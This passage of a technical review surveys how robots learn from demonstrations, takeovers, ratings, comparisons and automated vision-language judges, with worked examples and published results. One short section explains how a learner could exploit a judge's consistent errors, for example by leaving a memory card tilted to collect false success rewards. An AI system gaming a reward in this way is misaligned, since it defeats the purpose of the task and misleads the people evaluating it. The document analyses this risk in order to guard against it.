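Physical Intelligence also showed its RECAP-trained policies working for long periods. Amin and colleagues report that a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, though the company's web page gives the times as 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. In other demonstrations, a robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and another assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs show that the policies can work for hours in realistic surroundings, but they do not establish a success rate, since the company chose which runs to show.

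*Learning while Deploying* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one policy on both autonomous attempts and human takeovers from 16 two-armed robots. It reports an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, including restocking groceries.

Commercial users have mostly relied on supervised learning. In February 2026, two partner companies described using an earlier model, π0.6, on the website of Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave's robots folded laundry at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's packed customers' orders in warehouses. Both companies used versions fine-tuned on demonstrations, without RECAP. Including Weave's data in the model's original training halved human interventions per load of laundry.

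Ultra reported 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If this is a share of working time, remote staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. These takeovers ensure that the customer's orders are packed correctly, and they also give the developers data for the next version of the model, though the remote worker's first aim is to finish the order rather than to teach the robot.

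By October 2026, companies were using Physical Intelligence's models for tasks such as loading a truck with an autonomous wheel loader. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a process in which developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, test it on their robot and then gather more data for the situations in which it failed. This resembles DAgger more than RECAP, because people supply the actions that the robot learns to copy. The robot maker Almond spent four days teaching its robot this way to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly.

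## Machines as advisers

A company that adds robots also has to add people to help them, unless software takes over some of the teaching. Researchers have automated several parts of the job, including stepping in when an attempt goes wrong, judging whether it succeeded and choosing what the robot should practise next.

### Detecting a stalled attempt

In HIL-SERL, the operator has to watch for moments when the arm gets stuck and take over. UniIntervene, which Deng, Gao and colleagues introduced in June 2026, gives most of these takeovers to a program. The program has to detect that an attempt has stalled even when nothing has broken, so it relies on V, an estimate of progress.

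A small vision-language model learns to make this estimate from recordings of earlier attempts. In a successful recording of 101 steps, the target for V is 0 at the first image, 0.5 at the 51st and 1 at the last. In a failed recording, the target is 0 throughout. On insertion recordings kept out of training, V averaged 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. The targets are crude, since they rise even during a pause in a successful attempt and stay at 0 even when a failed attempt starts well.

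The program then compares recent changes in V with a minimum pace of 0.005 per step, at which a whole task would take 200 steps:

R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in V from i steps ago, and the sum covers the last eight steps. A second model estimates R from those changes and the predicted result of the robot's current action. With the published settings, the program takes over when this estimate reaches zero.

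Suppose V is 0.3. If V has not changed for eight steps, R is 0.020 and the program takes over. If V has risen by 0.01 at every step, R is −0.020. If V drops once by 0.01 after seven such rises, R is −0.006, so a brief setback does not trigger a takeover.

The program searches a memory of 120 to 240 examples per task to get the robot moving again. Each example pairs a state with a more promising one that followed in the same recording. The program finds the example whose first state looks most like the present one and takes its later state as the goal. A separate policy, trained by behaviour cloning, then makes eight moves towards that goal. The resulting data go into the replay buffer, and a person can still take over if the robot is in danger.

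Deng and colleagues report 8.6% higher average success than HIL-SERL and 57% fewer human interventions across five tasks. In absolute terms, success rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. Each average comes from 100 trials, so the difference in success could easily be due to chance.

In a second comparison by Lin and colleagues, on a partly different set of tasks, both systems averaged 83.67% success, but people controlled 54% of the steps with HIL-SERL and 19% with UniIntervene. The reduction in human effort is therefore better supported than the gain in success. However, UniIntervene's intervention rates for two of the tasks are identical in both papers, so they may not be new measurements. The rates also leave out the work of collecting the earlier recordings and the time people spend watching.

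### Learning when to stop helping

UniIntervene learns when and how to help before practice begins, and its rules then stay fixed while the robot improves. UniIntervene++ (October 2026) learns these decisions during practice. It repeatedly gives control to one of three controllers for a short stretch:

- the robot's own policy
- trajectory correction, which steers the gripper towards a point on a successful demonstration
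- CodePolicy, a program that combines movements and gripper commands for the task, using estimates of where the objects are

A form of Q-learning estimates the value of each choice. Its reward is the task reward minus small penalties for using a helper and for keeping control too long.

A reliable helper could stay in control so much that the policy's improvement goes undetected. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly withholds help for a set number of steps. The robot passes this test if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After the robot passes several tests, the periods without help become longer. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

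UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67% success across five tasks, with people controlling only 0.77% of the training steps. But people and automated helpers together still controlled 56% of the steps.

CodePolicy helped the most. Without it, the robot never succeeded at the ring task or at folding a towel. The competing methods had no such program, so part of UniIntervene++'s lead may come from the knowledge of each task built into CodePolicy. Learning when to use each controller also helped. Choosing among the same three controllers with fixed probabilities instead lowered the success rate from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding.

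### Judging success from video

When a robot practises without a person, a general-purpose vision-language model can judge whether an attempt succeeded, without special training. A program sends the model the instruction and images of the attempt, and the model's yes-or-no answer becomes the reward.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models as judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded on real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model identifies correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. One specialised detector had a published accuracy of 81%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, and on FailBench the detector classified nearly every attempt as a failure.

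The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Models did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. All five specialised failure detectors did worse than the general models they were trained from.

When the images were ambiguous, models tended to report success. In one recording, an apple fell before it reached a bowl, but a model described it as clearly visible inside. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised the best model's score by only 2.3 percentage points.

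Other tests have produced much better results in narrower settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for a specially trained judge on 268 new attempts by one model of robot. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five general-purpose models 100 pairs of images taken before and after attempts in their own workspace, and accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. Some of these models were newer than those in FailBench, which may explain part of the difference. The familiar setting probably helped too, so developers should test a judge on their own robot and task before using its answers as rewards.

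### What false successes do to a learner

When success is rare, false rewards can outnumber correct ones. *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a model that generates videos of robots, includes a test of GPT-5 as a judge of 100 real clips. GPT-5 recognised 66% of the successes and wrongly accepted 10% of the failures. At those rates, 1,000 practice attempts would produce these rewards:

| Robot's true success rate | Correct rewards | False rewards | Share of rewards that are correct |
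|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330 | 50 | 87% |
| 10% | 66 | 90 | 42% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 6% |

Even if an automatic judge correctly identifies 95% of successes and 95% of failures, only about 16% of the rewards it gives will be for real successes when the robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts. This is one reason automatic judges suit pretrained policies, which already succeed fairly often, better than policies learning from scratch.

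If the mistakes are random, the robot can still learn, but slowly. With true success rate p, the average reward is

0.10(1 − p) + 0.66p = 0.10 + 0.56p

When the success rate rises from 1% to 2%, the average reward rises only from 0.106 to 0.111. Detecting that improvement takes about 21 times as many attempts as it would with a perfect judge, because the difference in average reward is smaller and the rewards vary more.

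Consistent mistakes are worse because the robot can learn to exploit them. If the judge accepted a tilted memory card 80% of the time, always leaving the card tilted would earn an average reward of 0.80, more than the 0.66 for always inserting it properly.

### Choosing what to practise

Fang and colleagues' system, FIND, uses a vision-language model to judge attempts and choose the next task. Their robot arm had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so it could start each attempt with the objects wherever the last one had left them, without a separate reset.

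Before each attempt, the model identifies which tasks are possible in the scene. The program then chooses one at random, weighting each by 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The program would choose the weakest task 57% of the time and the strongest only 7%. A minimum weight keeps even mastered tasks in the rotation, so the system can detect whether the robot gets worse at them.

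The policy is a frozen VLA with a small residual policy that corrects its actions. The robot uses a correction only if the critic predicts that the correction will work better than the VLA's original action.

Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged the test attempts independently of the model. Success improved much less when the researchers removed either the preference for weak tasks or the check on corrections.

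In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position. That is once every 12 minutes on average, so someone had to stay nearby. FIND also needs tasks that undo one another.

### Learning from the successes of 96 robots

A robot that fails at one step may be able to learn from another robot that got it right. *Learning from Fleet Experience* calls this approach Collective Experience Learning. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the companies Infinigence AI and AgiBot developed it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026).

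All the robots share one policy, which learns only by imitating successful attempts. Failures determine which parts of those attempts it practises most:

1. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, allowing for differences in speed.
3. It selects the ten closest matches, with a second of action on either side, and trains on them more often.

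If one robot drops a phone charger beside its slot, for example, the policy gets extra training on how other robots placed theirs.

With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had not supplied any training data. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded in 75% of attempts.

When eight robots shared experience, the policy became worse than it had been at the start on both phone packing and stool assembly. In a test with 16 robots, success at packing reached 86.7% with the search for similar moments. Without the search, the policy imitated the fleet's successes at random and succeeded only 64.2% of the time, which was worse than at the start.

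People also did much of the initial teaching. Across five tasks, average success reached 36.3% with demonstrations, 81.0% after training on human takeovers, and 97.3% after the robots learned from their own experience. During that last stage, people no longer had to control the robots, but they still had to label every attempt and reset the scene. The 96-robot fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. Without automation, the work of labeling and resetting grows with the fleet.

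### Using human videos to correct failures

Copying another robot's action may not work if the objects are in different positions. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed DGAC, which instead generates corrections for the scene in which the robot failed. It uses three models trained on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. One proposes actions, another predicts their effects, and the third estimates progress towards the goal. About 400 automatic practice attempts adapt the last two models to the robot.

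After a failure, DGAC looks for a successful moment with similar progress and a similar scene. It uses that moment to steer the policy towards several new actions, predicts the result of each and adds the most promising to the training data. Most of this happens on a computer, so the robot does not have to return to the point of failure and try every option.

Average success on seven tasks rose from 40% to 81% after two rounds of 20 attempts per task. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes, although the project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), describes the improvement as happening "without human intervention".

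Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections by returning the robot to 30 failed states. The highest-ranked correction led to success 19 times, the middle-ranked one 10 times and the lowest-ranked one once. The ranking was useful, though even the highest-ranked one failed about a third of the time. When a general-purpose vision-language model chose from the same options, the trained policy averaged 64% on five tasks, compared with 85% when DGAC's own models chose.

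The table shows how the work is divided in each system.

| System | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | Detects stalls and corrects them | Supply earlier recordings, watch for danger and sometimes take over |
| UniIntervene++ | Decides when to help, how to help and when to stop | Supply demonstrations and occasionally take over |
| FIND | Chooses tasks and judges attempts | Record 50 demonstrations per task, list the tasks and rescue stuck objects |
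| Collective Experience Learning | Finds useful examples from other robots | Train the starting policy, label attempts and reset scenes |
| DGAC | Generates and ranks corrections | Record 25 demonstrations per task, label attempts and reset scenes |

### The same mistake on every robot

The main objection to automated advice is that one error can spread across a whole fleet. Suppose 96 people each supervise one robot, and one of them accepts plugs that are not fully inserted. About 1% of the fleet's data would contain that mistake. If a single model with the same fault judged every robot, the mistake would affect the whole fleet, and collecting more data would not average it out. In a system like FIND, a false success would also make the robot seem better at the task, so it would practise that task less.

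Developers can also correct one shared judge more quickly than they can retrain 96 people, but they have to discover the mistake first. Navasardyan and colleagues found that using several models helped only slightly. Different models often made different mistakes, but a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. The vote scored 0.55 on contact-rich assembly.

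The systems described above use other checks. Fang and colleagues had people test FIND's policy every 20,000 steps. The final success rate was 70.4% according to the automatic judge and 71.9% according to people, so there was no sign that the robot had learned to fool the judge. Collective Experience Learning uses human labels and tests its policies on robots outside the training fleet. It also discards commands meant for a robot program that has since crashed, which prevents the training data from pairing an action with the wrong images but does not catch mistaken labels.

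DGAC rejects a correction if it cannot find a sufficiently similar success. Chen and colleagues tested this filter on eight failures after which the task was no longer possible. Even so, 18% of the images from these failures passed every check and supplied training examples, which made up about 7% of all the corrections used in training.

None of these experiments combined a large fleet with an automatic judge. FIND used one robot arm, and people labelled the attempts of all 96 robots in the fleet study. It is therefore reasonable to predict that a judging error could affect a whole fleet, but these studies did not test this. Regular human checks could catch such an error with little work. If a tenth of the reported successes are false, a person who reviews 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false success, however large the fleet is.

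## How the advice sources compare

Every kind of advice takes somebody's time, and few teams have time to collect every kind. The table compares six sources for a task such as inserting the memory card. It lists ratings and comparisons separately because they place different demands on the teacher.

| Source | Skill the teacher needs | Human time | Information per response | States covered | Can the learner surpass the teacher? | Typical failure |
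|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Operating the robot through the whole task | Minutes for a short task, before practice begins | High: every action in an attempt | Mostly those on successful paths | Not by copying alone, but yes with a reward | Small errors carry the robot into unfamiliar states |
| Ratings | Recognising a good action or result | Watching the robot practise | Low: one bit for a yes or no | Those the robot visits while someone watches | Yes | The program credits a late rating to the wrong action |
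| Comparisons | Recognising the better of two attempts | 3 to 5 seconds each, often for hundreds | At most one bit | Those in the clips | Yes | The learned reward favours a sign of success over success itself |
| Suggested actions | Knowing a better action and naming it in time | Watching, unless the robot asks for help | log₂ n bits for a choice among n actions | Those the robot visits, plus similar ones if the program stores the advice | Yes, if the advice loses weight over time | The program reuses a hint where it does not apply |
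| Takeovers | Operating the robot from an awkward position | Watching nearly all of the practice | Fairly high: several actions and the moment of takeover | Those around the robot's mistakes | Yes, if the robot also learns from reward or from the timing of takeovers | Long rescues make the preceding mistake look valuable |
| Machine advisers | None during practice, but expertise to set up and check | Setup, checks and often resets | Anything from a yes or no to a sequence of actions | Any the machine can observe, though less reliably in unfamiliar ones | Yes, if the measure of success is accurate | One error misleads every robot |

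A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A suggestion that picks one of eight actions carries up to three bits. Mistaken or predictable advice gives the robot less information.

### One formula for many kinds of advice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret such different responses. They treat each response as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to prefer options with a higher reward. If the person has the reward function r in mind, the probability of choice c is

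P(c | r) = exp(β × expected reward of what c implies) / Σ exp(β × expected reward of what c′ implies)

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, from choosing at random at β = 0 to almost always choosing the best at very large β. With two clips and β = 1, the equation is the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

"What c implies" translates a response into robot behaviour:

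- In a comparison, the options are the two clips.
- In a demonstration, they are all the paths the teacher could have shown.
- In a correction, they are all the ways the teacher could have moved the arm, each of which implies a modified path.
- When someone switches the robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on. "Off" implies that the robot stays where it is.
- Approval implies the path the robot took, and disapproval implies the path the person expected. This allows for the shifting standards in the virtual-dog experiment.
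- An instruction such as "avoid the rug" implies every path that avoids the rug, and the formula averages their rewards.

For a suggested action, the options are the actions available at that moment, and Q takes the place of the reward.

### What a demonstration and a comparison rule out

Suppose a robot can push the memory card in quickly and hard, push it in slowly and gently, or hover over the slot. Its teacher has one of three rewards in mind, and the robot initially assigns them equal probability. The last two columns show each reward's probability after the teacher either demonstrates the gentle push or prefers a clip of it to a clip of the quick one. All the numbers are invented, with β = 1.

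| Candidate reward | Quick push | Gentle push | Hovering | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast insertion | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 7% |
| Gentle insertion | 1 | 3 | 0 | 79% | 51% |
| No contact | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11% | 42% |

If the teacher wanted a fast insertion, the chance of demonstrating the gentle push would be exp(1) / [exp(3) + exp(1) + exp(0)], or 0.11. If the teacher wanted a gentle insertion, it would be 0.84, and if the teacher wanted no contact, it would again be 0.11. The program multiplies these chances by the starting probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1 (the percentages in the table are rounded).

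If the teacher never makes mistakes, a response can rule out a reward completely. The demonstration shows that the gentle push is the best of the three options, which leaves only "gentle insertion". The comparison rules out only "fast insertion", because a teacher who wanted no contact would also prefer the gentle push to the quick one. A second comparison, between the gentle push and hovering, would then identify the reward.

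### What the formula assumes about people

The formula assumes that teachers know what they want, want the same thing throughout the session, and understand what the robot will do in response. It also assumes that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and the program needs a reasonable value for β.

The program also has to assume which options the teacher considered. Suppose the teacher wants a gentle insertion, but the mouse is too crude for a gentle push. The teacher demonstrates the quick push because it is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0. If the program assumes that the gentle push was available and that the teacher never makes mistakes, it will infer that the teacher wants speed. If it accounted for the mouse's limits, it would rule out only "no contact". Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of its teacher may infer a worse reward than a designer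 could write by hand.

The program normally combines several responses by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that mistakes are independent. A teacher who repeats the same mistake can therefore mislead it, as with Policy Shaping.

### Ratings and suggested actions with real people

A suggestion can carry more information than a rating, but people have to get it right. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues tested this in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with 20 students and the simulated car in the valley. The students had no machine learning experience, and the researchers explained the best strategy to them beforehand. Ten could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and the other ten could suggest left or right. Each student taught for one episode, with about half a second to respond at each step.

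The suggestions were about twice as accurate as the ratings, and the students who gave them responded at nearly twice the rate. The difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in response rate is less certain (p = 0.11) and counts as significant only because the researchers set an unusually lenient threshold of 0.1146. About 66% of the ratings were positive, which suggests that these students, like Sophie's teachers, preferred to give praise.

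Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions explain much of the difference in accuracy. If "left" arrives one step late, it is usually still good advice, because the best action is often the same in the next state. A late "yes" may be applied to a different action from the one the person meant, especially early in training, when the learner often changes direction. Their program added each rating to the reward for a single step. TAMER spreads the credit over several recent actions, so delays should affect it less.

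In the master's thesis *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kircher (2019) compared TAMER, which learns from ratings, with a program that learned from suggested actions. Five people trained the same simulated car with both, three times each. When tested without help, the car reached the top of the hill within the time limit in 90.2% of tests after training with suggestions and 18.4% after training with ratings. With ratings, the car often stopped trying one of the two directions, and Kircher concluded that TAMER was not robust enough to mistaken ratings.

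Kircher then changed how the program represented states and actions and repeated the study with five people. This time the success rates were 75% for suggestions and 72% for ratings, so the large gap in the first study was partly due to the software. People gave fewer ratings as the car improved, but the number of suggestions did not clearly fall. Ratings may save the teacher some time, because a person has to watch the learner to rate it and may notice sooner that it no longer needs help.

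Suggestions did better in the other tests. In a grid world where a taxi had to collect passengers and avoid holes, five people could respond up to 20 times per episode. At the slower of two speeds, the taxi completed an average of 7.2 out of 7.6 training episodes with suggestions, compared with 1.8 out of 12 with ratings. All five people found suggestions easier to give.

In a simulated moon landing, the usefulness of suggestions depended heavily on the teacher's skill. After a lot of practice, Kircher taught the lander using only suggestions, and it landed safely in 83.6% of tests. With only ratings, it never landed safely. Two beginners then taught the lander, which this time also learned from the game's reward. On their first try, it landed in at most 1% of tests with either kind of advice. A week later, one beginner reached 44% with suggestions, but the other still had no success with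 them.

When Kircher used simulated teachers, ratings and suggestions worked about equally well. Simulated teachers do not react late or change strategy halfway through, so these results miss the differences between ratings and suggestions that mattered with people. But the studies with people were small, and all of them used simulated tasks with a handful of possible actions. They support suggestions over ratings for a robot with a few named actions, but provide little evidence for an arm that must be given six numbers ten times a second.

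### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people teach a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. Each person taught it twice, once with five keyboard demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. For each person and method, the program inferred a reward, trained a policy on it in simulation and ran the policy on the real arm in a slightly different layout.

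People thought the arm did the task better after a mix of one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and they preferred to teach this way in future. With five demonstrations, the program sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that the arm did not try to reach the goal. Many people found the arm hard to control, which made their demonstrations worse, but participants did not rate the mixed method as significantly easier. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each new question, or about 11 minutes for all 15.

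Bıyık and colleagues used simulated teachers to test how many demonstrations to collect. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the program had learned the reward as well as it did from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. In two tasks, three demonstrations worked better than one, but they worked worse in the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Several poor demonstrations can make the program strongly favor the wrong reward, which later comparisons then have to correct.

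The order in which a robot receives different types of advice also matters. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues let a program request whichever type of response it calculated would narrow down the reward most. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons later. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in theory and simulation. Demonstrations left the least uncertainty about the reward when there were five responses of each type, but with unlimited responses, comparisons left the least, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

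The memory-card example shows why. A demonstration of the gentle push reveals that it beats the other two options, but not whether the quick push is better than hovering. More demonstrations in the same situation would not reveal this, because the teacher would always show the gentle push. Comparing the quick push with hovering would reveal which is better, and this could matter later, for example if the robot gets a stiffer gripper and can no longer push gently.

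Larian and colleagues also showed that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If no fragile part lies near the robot's path, the teacher's choices cannot show how far the robot should stay from one. Their program therefore picks environments that reveal different aspects of the reward, then chooses the feedback to collect in each. With the same amount of feedback, it performed better in new environments than a program that spread its questions evenly.

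### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop may give little thought to how close the cup comes to people. The usual method assumes that the person demonstrated every feature of the task with equal care, so the first comparisons are used to correct the resulting errors. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sorts the features into three groups before asking the person anything. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about relevant features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no effect on the reward.

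The robot then asks the person to compare paths that differ in the neglected features, and explains what to look for. In simulation, starting from the sorted features improved results by up to 30.8% over the usual method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the sorting and the explanations each helped the program recover the intended reward, and they worked best together.

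More demonstrations could also fill the gaps, but Merker and colleagues argue that this would rely on a person who had trouble with those features the first time.

### Training on several types at once

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. They generated the feedback using trained programs and the true reward instead of human teachers.

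Each type of advice could teach the learner something useful, and comparisons were not consistently the best. The two types based on descriptions generally did best and were the most robust to errors the researchers added. They would be hard to collect from people, though, because a person would have to judge a whole cluster of sensor readings and motor commands. The experiments also used far more data than a single teacher could provide. Each type had 10,000 examples, and 10,000 comparisons at three to five seconds each would take 8 to 14 hours.

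Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models. On one simulated walking task, this matched the best single type. On another, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Giving more weight to the more confident models did not reliably fix this. Adding a weak source can therefore cancel part of the benefit of a strong one. Early tests suggested that a well-chosen subset works better than all six.

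Combinations of advice sources have worked better on physical robots when each source covers a different part of the problem. In HIL-SERL, for instance, demonstrations provided the first successes, and takeovers covered mistakes that the demonstrations did not show. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another kind of correction, in which the person moves something in the scene instead of the robot.

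The robot can also learn from which of these channels the teacher chooses. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or speak to it. The robot could infer that stopping was better, for example because its plan was too dangerous to fix with a small adjustment.

### Choosing a source for the situation

If nobody can demonstrate the task, people can still compare attempts, as long as they can recognise a better one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* recommends feedback for the same reason. But a robot needs a lot of practice to learn from comparisons alone, so most of that practice would have to happen in simulation. If the robot already gets close and the teacher can see what is wrong, "more" and "less" corrections, like those used for ball-in-a-cup, may be quicker.

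An unskilled teacher could start by recording one rough demonstration, then judge which of two robot behaviors is better. Guiding the arm by hand is a sensible way to record the demonstration. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice before they felt ready to guide an arm by hand than to control it remotely, though half of them were already experts in training robots. If the robot has only a few possible actions, a beginner who understands the task can suggest which to take. These suggestions can be less detailed if the robot has already learned to follow simple directions.

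Ratings and comparisons arrive too late to help in a dangerous state. A person can take over if the danger develops slowly, such as when a card starts to tilt, but faster dangers require automatic limits on force and position. An emergency stop protects the robot but teaches it little, so the teacher should follow it with more informative advice, such as a demonstration starting from a safe position just before the mistake.

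A nearly competent robot gains little from more demonstrations of what it already does well. Takeovers are more useful because they happen where it still fails. But a takeover can leave the robot further from success, as the Q-OIL recordings showed, so the program should evaluate each correction by its results. Once the robot matches its teacher, further improvement has to come from the task reward or from a person comparing its attempts. A person can still tell, for example, which of two successful insertions was gentler. At this point, an automatic judge can also do much of the routine scoring in place of a person.
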